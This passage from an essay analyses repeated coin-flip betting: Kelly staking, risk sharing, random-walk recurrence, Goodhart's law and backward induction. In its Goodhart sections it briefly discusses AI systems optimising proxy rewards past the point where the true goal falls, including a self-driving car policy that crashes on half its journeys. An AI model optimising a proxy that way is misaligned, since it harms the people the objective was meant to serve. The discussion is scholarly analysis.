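| Without limit | +0.049 (ln 1.05) | 13,150 |

Sharing does not change anyone's expected wealth, which grows by 5% a round in every row. It makes the swings smaller, and smaller swings reduce growth less. Staking less also makes the swings smaller, and the two methods can be combined. Two players who share do best when each stakes a little under half of their wealth, which gives a growth rate of about 1.2% a round, roughly twice the best a lone player can achieve. In a group of five or more, the greedy choice of staking everything gives the highest growth rate as well as the highest expected value.

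Peters and Adamou (2015) use the same reasoning in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* to explain why living things share resources. They model wealth, or an organism's mass, as geometric Brownian motion, a continuous version of the coin game with average growth rate μ and fluctuation strength σ. An individual alone grows at a long-run rate of μ − σ²/2. When N individuals share equally, the rate rises to μ − σ²/(2N). With μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2025, the values that match the coin game, the long-run rate is about −0.051 for one individual, −0.001 for two and +0.016 for three.

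Members who maximise expected wealth have no reason to start sharing, and whoever is ahead has a reason to stop. If one of two coin players throws heads and the other tails, they have 150 and 60, and equal sharing leaves each with 105. If the winner kept the 150, their expected wealth would be higher at every later date. But they would then be playing alone, with a growth rate of −0.053 instead of −0.002. After about seven more tosses, the typical wealth of a winner who kept sharing would overtake that of one who left.

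Peters and Adamou avoid the problem of members leaving by assuming that a mutation forces them to share. They also assume that sharing costs nothing, but acknowledge that real costs could make it not worthwhile. They start with identical members, then allow them to differ and find that a strong member can gain by sharing with a weaker one. For example, a member with μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2 has a growth rate of −0.05 alone. If it shared with a partner whose μ is −0.04 and whose fluctuations are equally strong, both would have a growth rate of −0.045, which is slightly better for the first member even though the partner's expected wealth is shrinking.

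Sharing works less well if the members' luck is correlated. If every coin player bets on the same toss, they all win or lose together, and dividing the money changes nothing. In the model of Peters and Adamou, when each pair of members has a correlation of ρ, even an infinitely large group cannot grow faster than μ − ρσ²/2. With μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2, this limit is zero at ρ = 0.5, so at higher correlations the group cannot grow, however many members it has.

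Who shares with whom also matters. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019), by Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues, studies groups whose members share only with their neighbours in a network. Cooperation still generally raises each member's growth rate, but some members can end up with far more than others.

### Averaging without sharing

A large group gains much less from its size if its members don't share their money. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, track the average wealth of N players who each keep their own money. If a lone player's wealth shrinks in the long run, this average eventually shrinks at the same rate for any finite N.

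Their proof uses the fact that an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. After t rounds, the typical player's logarithm of wealth has fallen by an amount proportional to t, while the luckiest of N players leads the typical player by an amount that grows only in proportion to √t. Eventually, even the luckiest player has less than they started with, so the average has fallen too. In the coin game, if 1,000 players stake everything for 1,000 tosses, the chance that any of them finishes ahead is only about 13%.

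The growth rate of the average therefore depends on whether the number of players or the length of the game goes to infinity first. It is μ, the expected rate, if the number of players grows without limit while the length of the game stays fixed, and μ − σ²/2 if a fixed number of players play forever.

Real groups and real games are both finite, so Peters and Klein used simulations to see how long the average of a group follows the expected value. They set μ to 0.05 and σ² to 0.2, very close to the coin game, and ran 10,000 simulations for each of several group sizes up to 1,024. They then recorded when the median group's average first differed from the expected value by as much as each player's starting wealth. The time was about

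9.46 + 3.88 ln N.

This is about 18 time units for 10 players and about 36 for 1,000, so a hundred times as many players only doubles the time. If the formula held far beyond the group sizes tested, reaching 100 time units would take about 14 billion players.

The physicist S. Redner's earlier argument also implied that the required number of players rises exponentially with time, because the chance of an unbroken run of gains falls exponentially with its length. Peters and Klein agree that the time before the average departs from the expected value grows roughly with the logarithm of the group size, but they find that this time is shorter than his argument suggests. *Functional limit theorems for sums of independent geometric Lévy processes* (2009) finds a similar logarithmic boundary between the near and the remote future of a large portfolio of independent assets.

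## When a path keeps coming back to its start

In the coin game, a player who stakes half of current wealth has a growth rate of zero. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1.25 and tails by 0.8, and because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, each head exactly cancels one tail. Wealth therefore depends only on the lead D, which is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails:

W = 100 × 1.25ᴰ.

Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the player has exactly 100 again, whatever the order or number of tosses. But expected wealth grows by 2.5% a round. After 1,000 rounds, expected wealth is about 5.3 trillion, while median wealth is still 100.

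The mean rises because a lead in heads gains more money than an equal lead in tails loses. A lead of ten heads turns 100 into 931, a gain of 831. A lead of ten tails is just as likely and turns 100 into 10.7, a loss of only 89. The average of the two results is 471.

### A certain return with an infinite expected wait

At this stake, each toss moves the logarithm of wealth up or down by the same amount, about 0.223, with equal probability. Such a process is a fair random walk. LibreTexts' *Random Walks in Euclidean Space* derives the chance that it stands exactly at its start after 2m tosses. There are 4ᵐ equally likely sequences of heads and tails, so the chance is

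C(2m, m) / 4ᵐ,

where C(2m, m) is the number of sequences with m heads and m tails. This gives 50% after two tosses, about 8% after 100 and 2.5% after 1,000. After an odd number of tosses, the chance is zero.

Adding up these chances gives the expected number of returns. It is about 7 in the first 100 tosses, 24 in the first 1,000 and 79 in the first 10,000. The chance of being level keeps falling as the tosses continue, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit.

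A return is therefore certain. If the probability r of ever coming back were below 1, the number of returns would average r/(1 − r), because each return puts the player in the same position as at the start. That average is finite (99 if r is 0.99), but the expected number of returns is infinite, so r must be 1. The same holds after each return, so the player's wealth passes through 100 infinitely often. Mathematicians call such a walk recurrent.

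The expected wait for the first return is nevertheless infinite. Suppose the first toss lands heads, and let e be the expected number of further tosses until heads and tails are level. The next toss lands tails half the time, which ends the wait. Otherwise the player is two heads ahead and has to lose that lead one step at a time, with each step taking e tosses on average. This gives

e = 1 + ½ × 2e = 1 + e,

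which no finite number satisfies.

Half of all players are back at 100 after two tosses, and the average wait is infinite only because a few players wait so long. The last column below shows how much the waits of players who are back by the given toss contribute to the average over all players.

| Tosses | Players who have been back at 100 | Contribution to the average wait, in tosses |
|---|---|---|
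| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 92.0% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 25 |
| 10,000 | 99.2% | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.92% | 798 |

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares the walk to a drunk man who wanders away from a pub along a narrow street. He is certain to return, and if he takes one step a second, the chance that he passes the pub again within a day is about 99.7%. The lecture says he probably won't return the same day or even the same week because the expected return time is infinite, but an infinite expected return time doesn't make an early return unlikely.

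Although the player often returns to 100, wealth tends to move further from it as the tosses continue. After 1,000 tosses, the lead is typically about 32 in either direction, which is enough to multiply or divide wealth by more than 1,000. The chance that wealth is between 50 and 200 is 24% after 100 tosses but less than 8% after 1,000. By then, about half of the players have not returned to 100 since toss 500.

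### Growth, oscillation and ruin

The stake of one half is the boundary between two other kinds of long-run behaviour. Thorp describes all three in a theorem about players who always bet the same fraction of their wealth:

- If the growth rate is above zero, wealth tends to infinity. It eventually passes any level one cares to name and stays above it.
- If the growth rate is zero, wealth swings without limit in both directions. It rises above every level and falls below every positive level, again and again.
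- If the growth rate is below zero, wealth tends to nothing.

In the coin game, the first case covers stakes between 0 and 0.5, the second covers a stake of exactly 0.5, and the third covers stakes above 0.5. A player who stakes nothing also has a growth rate of zero, but keeps the original 100.

Thorp corrects an unnamed author who had claimed that wealth in the middle case tends back to its starting value. If wealth tended to 100, it would eventually stay close to 100, but this player's wealth keeps moving away again, to ever more distant values. *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018) correctly places certain ruin above a critical fraction and unlimited growth below it, but its summary wrongly counts the critical fraction itself, which is the middle case, among the ruinous stakes.

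That summary would be right for a player who cannot bet arbitrarily small sums. Suppose the coin player has to stop once wealth falls below 1 unit, which happens once tails outnumber heads by 21. A fair random walk eventually reaches every level, so this player is certain to stop at some point. The chance of stopping within 1,000 tosses is about 51%. Thorp remarks that real bettors in a deep downswing generally quit, unless the minimum bet eliminates them first.

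When the growth rate is zero, the average change per round in the logarithm of wealth settles at zero. The average gain in money per round never settles, because it is zero each time wealth returns to its starting value, but between returns wealth reaches peaks that grow faster than the number of rounds.

Thorp's three cases describe an endless game, and a finite one can turn out quite differently. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each bet with an expected profit of 14% of the amount staked. The bettor started each run with 1,000 and always bet the Kelly stake, so long-run growth was well above zero. The bettor finished ahead in 87% of the runs but had only 18 left in the worst one.

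A stake just above the boundary is also hard to distinguish from one exactly at it. A player who stakes 0.51 instead of 0.5 has a growth rate of about −0.05% a round, and it takes around 200,000 rounds for this decline to become as large as the typical effect of luck. At a stake of 0.6, it takes about 2,000. Until then, the player's wealth behaves much as it would at the boundary.

### Why the boundary is at twice the Kelly stake

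At the Kelly stake of F = 0.25, the gain from the favourable odds (0.1F) is 0.025 and the loss from fluctuations (0.2F²) is 0.0125, so the loss cancels half of the gain. Doubling the stake doubles the gain to 0.05 but quadruples the loss, also to 0.05, so the growth rate falls to zero.

The same holds for any bet with two equally likely outcomes and a favourable average. If a win adds a fraction b of the stake and a loss takes a fraction a, then one win and one loss together multiply wealth by

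(1 + bF)(1 − aF) = 1 + (b − a)F − abF².

This equals 1 when F is (b − a)/(ab), and it is largest at half that value.

The rule is only approximate when the two outcomes are not equally likely. On Thorp's 53% coin, growth stops at a stake of 11.97%, just under twice the 6% Kelly stake. If the coin wins 60% of the time, the Kelly stake is 20% and growth stops at about 38.9%. At 80%, the Kelly stake is 60% and growth stops at about 93%, whereas twice the Kelly stake would be 120%, more than the player owns. Thorp shows that the rule becomes exact again in the limit of very small and very frequent bets, which is a common way to model investment in securities.

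With unequal odds, a player at the boundary also may never return to exactly 100, because one win no longer cancels one loss. Wealth still comes within any distance of 100, however small, infinitely often.

Thorp's continuous model also gives the chance that wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value. For a player who bets c times the Kelly stake, with c no greater than 2, this chance is x raised to the power 2/c − 1. The chance of wealth ever falling to half its starting value is 12.5% at half the Kelly stake, 50% at the full stake and 79% at one and a half times the stake. At twice the Kelly stake the exponent is zero, so wealth is certain to fall to any given fraction of its starting value, however small. The figures for the coin game are almost the same.

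### Reaching the boundary by mistake

An agent can end up at twice the Kelly stake without being greedy. It only has to overestimate its advantage. If p is the chance of heads, Thorp's formula gives a Kelly stake of

F = (0.5p − 0.4(1 − p)) / (0.5 × 0.4) = 4.5p − 2,

as long as this is positive. For a fair coin, the result is 0.25. An agent that puts the chance of heads at five in nine, or 55.6%, calculates a stake of exactly 0.5. It expects its typical wealth to grow by about 2.5% a round, but the coin is fair, and its actual growth rate is zero.

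The agent has overestimated the chance of heads by less than six percentage points, but this doubles its estimate of the average profit, from 5% to 10% of the amount staked. As Ziemba points out, the Kelly bet is proportional to the average profit, so doubling the estimate also doubles the bet.

A short trial can easily produce such an error. Suppose a player tosses the fair coin 100 times and takes the observed share of heads as the true probability. The player has a 13.6% chance of seeing at least 56 heads, and would then stake more than half. The player is equally likely to see 44 heads or fewer, conclude that the game is unfavourable and stake nothing. With 1,000 tosses, the chance of each error falls to about one in 4,500.

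*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) analyses the same problem for even-money bets with a chance of winning slightly above one half, 0.5 + δ. A gambler who knows δ stakes 2δ and gets a growth rate of about 2δ². For a gambler who believes the margin is δ′ and stakes 2δ′, the growth rate is

2δ² − 2(δ′ − δ)².

Growth is therefore zero if the gambler believes the margin is twice its true size. The paper also considers errors that vary at random around zero, assuming that the gambler sits out whenever the margin seems negative. By its formula, a gambler whose typical error is as large as the true margin averages only about 24% of the best possible growth. If the typical error is more than about 1.2 times the true margin, average growth is negative.

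Overestimating returns is riskier than underestimating them. A gambler who is too pessimistic will at worst not bet and have a growth rate of zero, while one who is too optimistic can have a growth rate far below zero. Thorp also expects investors to overestimate their returns more often than they underestimate them, partly because a strategy that looks good in past data may have done well by chance, and partly because a successful strategy attracts competitors.

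He therefore recommends staking less than the calculated amount. Half the Kelly stake still gives about three quarters of the maximum growth if the estimate is right, and it is exactly the right stake if the true advantage is only half of the estimate. In the coin game, an agent that believed in the 55.6% chance but halved its calculated stake would bet 0.25. Thorp also used conservative estimates of the advantage when he tested a sports betting system in 1994. Over 101 days of betting, 50,000 dollars grew to 173,000, though he says luck may explain part of the profit.

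### Double or nothing

In the most extreme case, an agent stakes all its wealth on bets it can lose. Lynn's *The Kelly Criterion* considers an even-money bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who stakes all their money on heads each round either doubles it or loses it. Their expected wealth grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, or 20%, per round, but they lose everything the first time the coin lands tails.

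| Rounds | Expected wealth | Chance of having any money left | Wealth of a survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60% | 200 |
| 5 | 249 | 7.8% | 3,200 |
| 10 | 619 | 0.6% | 102,400 |
| 20 | 3,834 | 0.004% | about 105 million |

Median wealth is zero from the second round on and can never recover, unlike the wealth of the player who stakes half in the coin game.

The same happens with a much smaller advantage. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) notes that expected wealth is highest at the largest permitted bet even if the coin only slightly favours the player. With a 50.1% chance of heads, a player who maximises expected wealth stakes everything. Expected wealth then rises by 0.2% a round, and the chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.1%.

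Thorp observes that a player who only wants to avoid ruin should make the smallest bet allowed, but that this also minimises the expected gain. On the 60% coin, the Kelly stake of 20% lies between that minimum and betting everything, and gives typical growth of about 2% a round.

People overbet on this coin even when they know the odds. Lynn describes an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 25 dollars each to 61 people with financial or quantitative training. The participants could bet on a simulated 60% coin for half an hour, long enough for about 300 tosses, and could win up to 250 dollars. If they had followed Kelly's advice, about 95% of them should have reached that limit. Only 21% did, and 28% lost everything.

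Lynn also complains that popular accounts of the coin game say the gambler is bound to lose over time but mention only in passing that the gambler stakes everything on every toss. The outcome depends on the stake as well as the coin. Wealth keeps coming back to 100 only if the gambler stakes exactly half of it each time, and a gambler who stakes more to increase the expected return ends up with almost nothing.

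## Is this Goodhart's law?

In the coin game, betting more raises both expected and typical growth up to the Kelly stake, a quarter of the player's wealth, but raises only expected growth beyond it. Goodhart's law describes this pattern when a measure is a proxy for a goal, so the coin game is an example of the law only if the expected value is a proxy for something else.

### The argument in four premises

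The case for calling it Goodhart's law can be set out as follows.

1. The agent cares how its own single path goes.
2. It maximises the expected value as a stand-in for that.
3. Under weak optimisation, the expected value and the path improve together.
4. Under strong optimisation, the expected value keeps rising while the path gets worse.

If all four conditions hold, an agent that pushes the expected value high enough defeats its own purpose. The last two follow from arithmetic if we treat the stake as the strength of optimisation.

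| Stake F | Growth of expected wealth per round | Growth along a typical path per round | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5% | −5.1% | 10.1 |

The measure rises with each row of the table. The goal peaks at a stake of 0.25, falls by 0.5 to what the player would get by not betting, and is far below that at a stake of 1. *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009) describes the same divergence for investors. Without volatility, the portfolio with the highest yield maximises both growth rates, but when returns fluctuate, maximising one no longer maximises the other.

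Raising the stake improves the measure without improving the goal only when a player's results compound and too few others share the risk. With fixed bets, or in a pool of five or more players, raising the stake improves both.

### How well the four variants fit

The closest match is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the usual relationship between measure and goal fails at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. In a change of regime, a different process governs the extreme region, as when the link between height and wind speed changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. In model insufficiency, a simplified model leaves out terms that are small in the observed range but large outside it.

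The coin game has no change of regime, because one formula gives the growth rate at every stake. At low stakes, that rate is roughly 0.05F − 0.1F², but the second term is easy to overlook. At F = 0.01, it is only 2% of the first, so someone who had watched only tiny bets could reasonably assume that path growth equals expected growth.

The player in the puzzle doesn't have this excuse, because the player knows the odds and calculates the expected value correctly at every stake. More data would change nothing. The only mistake, if it is one, is the choice of what to maximise.

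The regressional variant needs random error between the measure and the goal, and the coin game has none, because each stake has exactly one expected growth rate and one path growth rate. Such error also would not by itself make the highest stake worse than no bet. The options that score highest on a noisy measure tend to do worse than their scores suggest, but on average they are still better than the rest. Regressional error does arise when the player has to estimate the chance of heads, especially if the player tries several coins and bets on the one that did best. The player can then stake too much even when maximising path growth.

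The coin game does not fit the causal variant of Goodhart's law, in which an intervention breaks a relationship that held while people only observed it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind. The variant looks promising because, as they point out, it requires neither uncertainty nor a misunderstanding. The coin player also intervenes, by setting the stake, but this does not change the relationship between expected growth and path growth. Someone who only recorded other players' stakes and results would find the same relationship.

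The adversarial variant requires somebody with different aims, and a coin toss involves no such person. A client could create such a conflict by paying a fund manager according to expected return. The manager would then have a reason to stake everything, even knowing that the client would probably lose the money.

### Why optimising a proxy reward can backfire

Karwowski and colleagues tested Goodhart's law in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes. They paired a true reward with proxy rewards that resembled it to varying degrees, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell once the pressure passed some point.

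Their explanation is geometric. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, determines how often the agent takes each action in each state. If these frequencies are the coordinates of a point, the points for all policies fill a solid with flat sides. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and a policy's expected return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

An optimiser that starts inside the solid moves straight in the direction of the proxy. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, this also raises the true reward. Eventually the optimiser reaches a wall and has to slide along it, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The optimiser can hit several walls in turn, and the risk that the true reward will fall grows as it gets closer to the proxy's maximum.

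Both rewards in this work are expected returns, so the theory doesn't compare an average with a single path. But the coin game fits the theory if the true reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth, because the expected change per round equals the growth rate along almost every path. Suppose a player can stake 0, 0.25 or 0.4, and starts by choosing each with equal probability. The player then changes these probabilities to raise expected growth as fast as possible.

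| Point in the process | Chance of staking 0 | Chance of staking 0.25 | Chance of staking 0.4 | Expected growth | Path growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.08% | 0.34% |
| Reaching the wall | 0% | 38% | 62% | 1.71% | 0.48% |
| Highest expected growth | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00% | 0.40% |

At first, the player mostly shifts probability from sitting out to staking 0.4, which raises both expected growth and path growth. This shift ends at the wall, where the chance of sitting out reaches zero. After that, the player can raise expected growth only by replacing stakes of 0.25 with stakes of 0.4, which lowers path growth.

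The result depends on which stakes are available. In this example, where the largest stake is 0.4, the two directions are about 43 degrees apart. If the largest stake is 1, they are about 161 degrees apart, and path growth falls from the first step. So the premise that measure and goal improve together under weak optimisation holds for a player who starts with small stakes, but not for one who starts by choosing at random among options that include staking everything.

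Karwowski and colleagues also propose a stopping rule. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, it halts the optimiser before any true reward within that angle could start to fall. The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. A coin player who knows the odds can avoid this loss by stopping at a stake of exactly 0.25.

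The turning point can rarely be located so precisely. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate it in advance for general-purpose AI systems, because the gap between what developers intend and what a system learns is itself unknown. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation on principle. In the coin game, a reversal can happen even when the gap is fully known, but this doesn't imply that people can usually calculate where a reversal begins. Even the coin player can't do so without a reliable estimate of the chance of heads.

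### Heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. Optimising harder means keeping only a smaller share of the options, the ones that score highest on the measure. They show that the result depends on the discrepancy's tail (how quickly large discrepancies become rare).

| Goal | Discrepancy | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
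|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps improving, although its correlation with the measure slowly fades |
| Bounded | Exponential | Improves, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | Improves, then falls back to its level without any selection |
| Bounded | Log-normal | In simulations, improves, falls and improves again; no proof yet |

A power law has a heavy tail, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. If the discrepancy between measure and goal follows a power law, then the larger it has to be to reach a threshold, the further it tends to overshoot. An option with a poor true score needs a larger discrepancy to get into the top group, so it tends to rank higher within that group than a good option does. Measure and goal are therefore negatively correlated among the top options.

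Even a measure that correlates strongly with its goal can fail in this way. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy tails, keeping less than the top 49% of options can be harmful if the overall correlation is 0.9. If the correlation is 0.99, keeping less than about the top 14% can be harmful. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539.

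In the coin game, wealth after many tosses also has a heavy tail, because a few very lucky paths account for most of the mean. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the tail of the discrepancy across options. In the coin game, the options are stakes and the discrepancy is the gap between expected growth and path growth. This gap is never more than about 10 percentage points, so it has no heavy tail. It also depends entirely on the stake, whereas most of their theorems assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Their results therefore don't explain why staking everything fails.

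Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal still improves without limit. They also constructed an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be large when the goal is small. In that example, strong optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster if the tail is lighter. So the way the discrepancy depends on the goal can matter, as well as how heavy the discrepancy's tail is.

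They call Goodhart's law "strong" when the goal falls to its minimum as the measure approaches its maximum. The coin game meets this definition without a heavy-tailed discrepancy, because a stake of 1 has both the highest expected growth and the lowest path growth of any stake from 0 to 1.

### What the expected value leaves out

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model in which the true value of a situation depends on several features, but the proxy includes only some of them. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who introduced the model, proved that when resources are limited, maximising the proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

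Goodhart's law comes close to describing what happens in the coin game. Path growth is roughly the average gain minus half the variance of the gain, so the player needs both a high average and steady results. The expected value depends only on the average, and maximising it makes the results as unsteady as the rules allow.

Neth points out that driving a feature to its minimum doesn't always leave the agent worse off. In his example, total value is happiness plus beauty, and limited resources mean that more of one eventually leaves less for the other. Maximising happiness alone gives a total of about 4.25, all of it happiness. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each.

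Similarly, a limit on stakes can protect the coin player. If the house allows no more than 40% of current wealth on a toss, a player who maximises expected wealth still has a path growth of 0.4% a round, about two thirds of the best possible rate. A limit of 50% or more does not protect the player.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that pursue a fixed proxy defined on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, very capable optimisation ends in catastrophe, and a system with the right limit on its capabilities produces valuable results. The paper's example of safe behaviour is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there.

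The coin player's results follow the same pattern, but for a different reason. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the proxy contains too little information about what the designer wants, and making it safe would take an impractical amount of data. The coin player already has all the relevant information and could fix the problem by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead.

### If expected money is the goal

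The main objection to this use of Goodhart's law concerns the first two premises. Some agents may value expected money itself. Such an agent values every extra unit of money equally and accepts any risk for a higher average. After 100 tosses at full stake, its expected wealth is 13,150, and it considers that worth an 86% chance of ending up poorer. Expected value is this agent's actual goal rather than a proxy, so optimising it can't damage some further goal. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* likewise treats the two ways of betting as right for different kinds of problem.

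*When Goodharting is optimal* argues more generally that some behaviour only looks like a Goodhart failure. Suppose a robot gets a reward for every turn it spends in one of two squares. It can't find out which square that is, but thinks the left one is slightly more likely. Its best policy is to go left and stay there, because moving back and forth would waste turns in between. This seems wrong because a tiny difference in probability makes the robot ignore the other square completely. But even someone who wanted the robot in the right-hand square would have agreed in advance to let it stay in whichever square it favoured, if they had thought it equally likely to favour either.

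The essay argues that people fear such extreme results because their values have diminishing returns. If each further turn in the same square is worth slightly less than the one before, the robot's best policy is to keep returning to both squares. Similarly, staking everything looks disastrous to someone who prefers a reliable moderate fortune to a tiny chance of an enormous one, but it is the best available bet for an agent without that preference.

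*The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, that maximising a proxy does less for the goal than maximising the goal itself, is trivially true. The second, that hard optimisation of the proxy eventually makes the goal fall, is much stronger. The coin game supports the second claim if path growth is the goal and expected wealth is the proxy, but not if expected wealth is the goal and path growth is the proxy.

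Suppose an agent wants expected money but maximises path growth. Raising its stake from 0 to 0.1 improves path growth by 0.4 percentage points and expected growth by 0.5. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.25 improves path growth by another 0.2 points and expected growth by 0.75. As the stake rises, expected growth, the real goal, improves more for each point gained in path growth, the proxy. This is the reverse of the usual Goodhart pattern. The agent still gives up a great deal of expected money, but optimising the proxy never leaves it worse off than not playing.

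The objection is right about agents that value expected money for its own sake. The argument from Goodhart's law is conditional. As Baumann and colleagues (2026) state it, the expected value is a poor objective if we care how an individual agent performs. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* goes further and calls a positive expected value "misleading for the individual gambler". It does mislead a gambler who takes it as a forecast of their own fortune, but not one who understands the odds and prefers the gamble anyway.

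However, many people who maximise expected values do use them as a proxy for something else. Baumann and colleagues (2023) imagine a self-driving car whose policy has a high average return because half of its journeys are very fast, although the other half end in a crash. The passenger cares about the journey they are on, so the average is a poor proxy for what they want. The car does exactly what its training objective rewards, but that objective is still a proxy, whatever the car itself might value, because the designer chose it to serve passengers.

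Whether a high-stakes policy is a Goodhart failure depends on whose goal the expected value is supposed to serve, and whether that person or company can share the risk. A company that owns thousands of delivery robots and pools their earnings may care about the average, while a person who owns one robot cares whether that robot survives.

The analogy with Goodhart's law mostly holds for a lone player who wants their own wealth to grow. Optimising expected value helps up to a point, then undoes the gain and finally does harm. But the usual diagnosis of a faulty measurement does not apply. Better data or a more accurate estimate of the expected value would only make this player more confident in staking everything, so the remedy has to be a limit on the stake or a different quantity to maximise.

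## Looking one step ahead compared with planning to the end

An agent that overbets in a repeated gamble may be looking only at the next round, or it may be maximising the wrong quantity. People often mistake one fault for the other. We can separate them by comparing the greedy agent, which maximises expected wealth after the next round, with an agent that plans ahead to maximise expected wealth after the last. If both place the same bets, short-sightedness is not causing the overbetting.

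### Working backwards from the last round

An exact plan is worked out backwards from the last round. No rounds follow that one, so the best choice is the one with the highest expected result. This gives a value to every amount of wealth the agent might have before the last round. In the round before, the agent makes the choice that leads to the highest expected value, and so on back to the start. This method is called backward induction. It relies on the mathematician Richard Bellman's principle that, whatever the early choices were, the rest of the best plan must be the best one for the state they led to.

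In the coin game, a player with wealth w who stakes a fraction F in the last round expects w(1 + 0.05F). The best stake is 1, so each unit of money held before the last round is worth 1.05 units at the end. In the round before, the player expects

1.05 × w(1 + 0.05F),

and the best stake is again 1. For example, a player with 100 and two rounds left who stakes everything will have 150 or 60 after the next toss. These are worth 157.5 and 63, or 110.25 on average. A stake of a quarter leads to 112.5 or 90, which are worth only 106.3 on average. Each earlier round multiplies the value by another 1.05, and the best stake never changes.

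The far-sighted player therefore stakes everything in every round, just as the greedy player does. Planning ahead could change the stake only if the value of an extra unit of money depended on the player's wealth, and in this game it does not.

Planning ahead also doesn't help a player who maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth. Staking a quarter of their wealth adds about 0.0062 to that expected logarithm in each round, however much they have, so they too can decide one round at a time. In the uncapped coin game, whether a player faces near-certain ruin or steady growth therefore depends entirely on which goal they pursue.

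### How a cap changes the plan

A cap on wealth can be enough to make a greedy player bet differently from one who plans ahead. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money, but the house caps a player's wealth at 200. A player has 100 and three flips left, and can bet in multiples of 50. The player wants the highest expected final wealth and values every unit of money equally.

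With one flip left, the player should stake everything, up to the amount needed to reach 200. From 150, for example, a stake of 50 leads to 200 or 100, for an expected value of 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 100 = 160. The player can then use the values with one flip left to calculate those with two left.

| Wealth | Value with one flip left | Value with two flips left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 60 | 72 |
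| 100 | 120 | 120 |
| 150 | 160 | 168 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |

The last column shows what each first stake is worth to a player who has 100 and three flips left:

- Staking nothing is worth 120.
- Staking 50 is worth 0.6 × 168 + 0.4 × 72 = 129.6.
- Staking 100 is worth 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120.

The greedy player stakes 100, because this adds 20 to expected wealth on the next flip, while a stake of 50 adds only 10. That flip ends the game, and the player has a 60% chance of finishing with 200. The far-sighted player stakes 50 and has a 64.8% chance of finishing with 200.

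The value of extra money now depends on how much the player already has. With two flips left, moving from 150 to 200 raises the player's prospects by 32, while falling from 50 to 0 lowers them by 72. A player near the cap has little left to win, and a player with nothing can't bet again, so the far-sighted player becomes cautious even without a built-in dislike of risk.

### The full coin-flip game

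The best-known version of this game is the experiment in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2016). Players started with 25 dollars and had about 300 flips, with a cap of 250 dollars. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* gives an exact solution for a player who knows the cap. The calculation covers every combination of wealth, in cents, and flips left, about 7.5 million in total. Arthur Breitman later found a formula that gives the value of each combination directly.

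The table compares the best plan with two simpler rules, Kelly staking and greedy play. The Kelly stake for this coin is 20% of current wealth, and the figures for it come from simulations on the same page. The greedy player maximises expected wealth after the next flip and never stakes more than is needed to reach the cap.

| Flips in the game | Best plan, expected dollars | Kelly stake, expected dollars | Greedy, expected dollars |
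|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| 10 | 63 | 37 | 48 |
| 50 | 139 | 110 | 48 |
| 100 | 192 | 168 | 48 |
| 300 | 247 | 236 | 48 |

The greedy player's expected wealth stops growing because nearly all greedy games end within ten flips. From 25 dollars, the player needs three heads in a row to reach 200. Another head takes the player to the cap of 250, while tails leaves 150, from which the player may still recover. Overall, the player has a 19% chance of reaching the cap and an 81% chance of going bust.

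The far-sighted player's expected result is $246.61. Nobody can win more than $250, so at most about 1.4% of these players can end with nothing. If every game ends at $250 or zero, 98.6% of the players reach $250.

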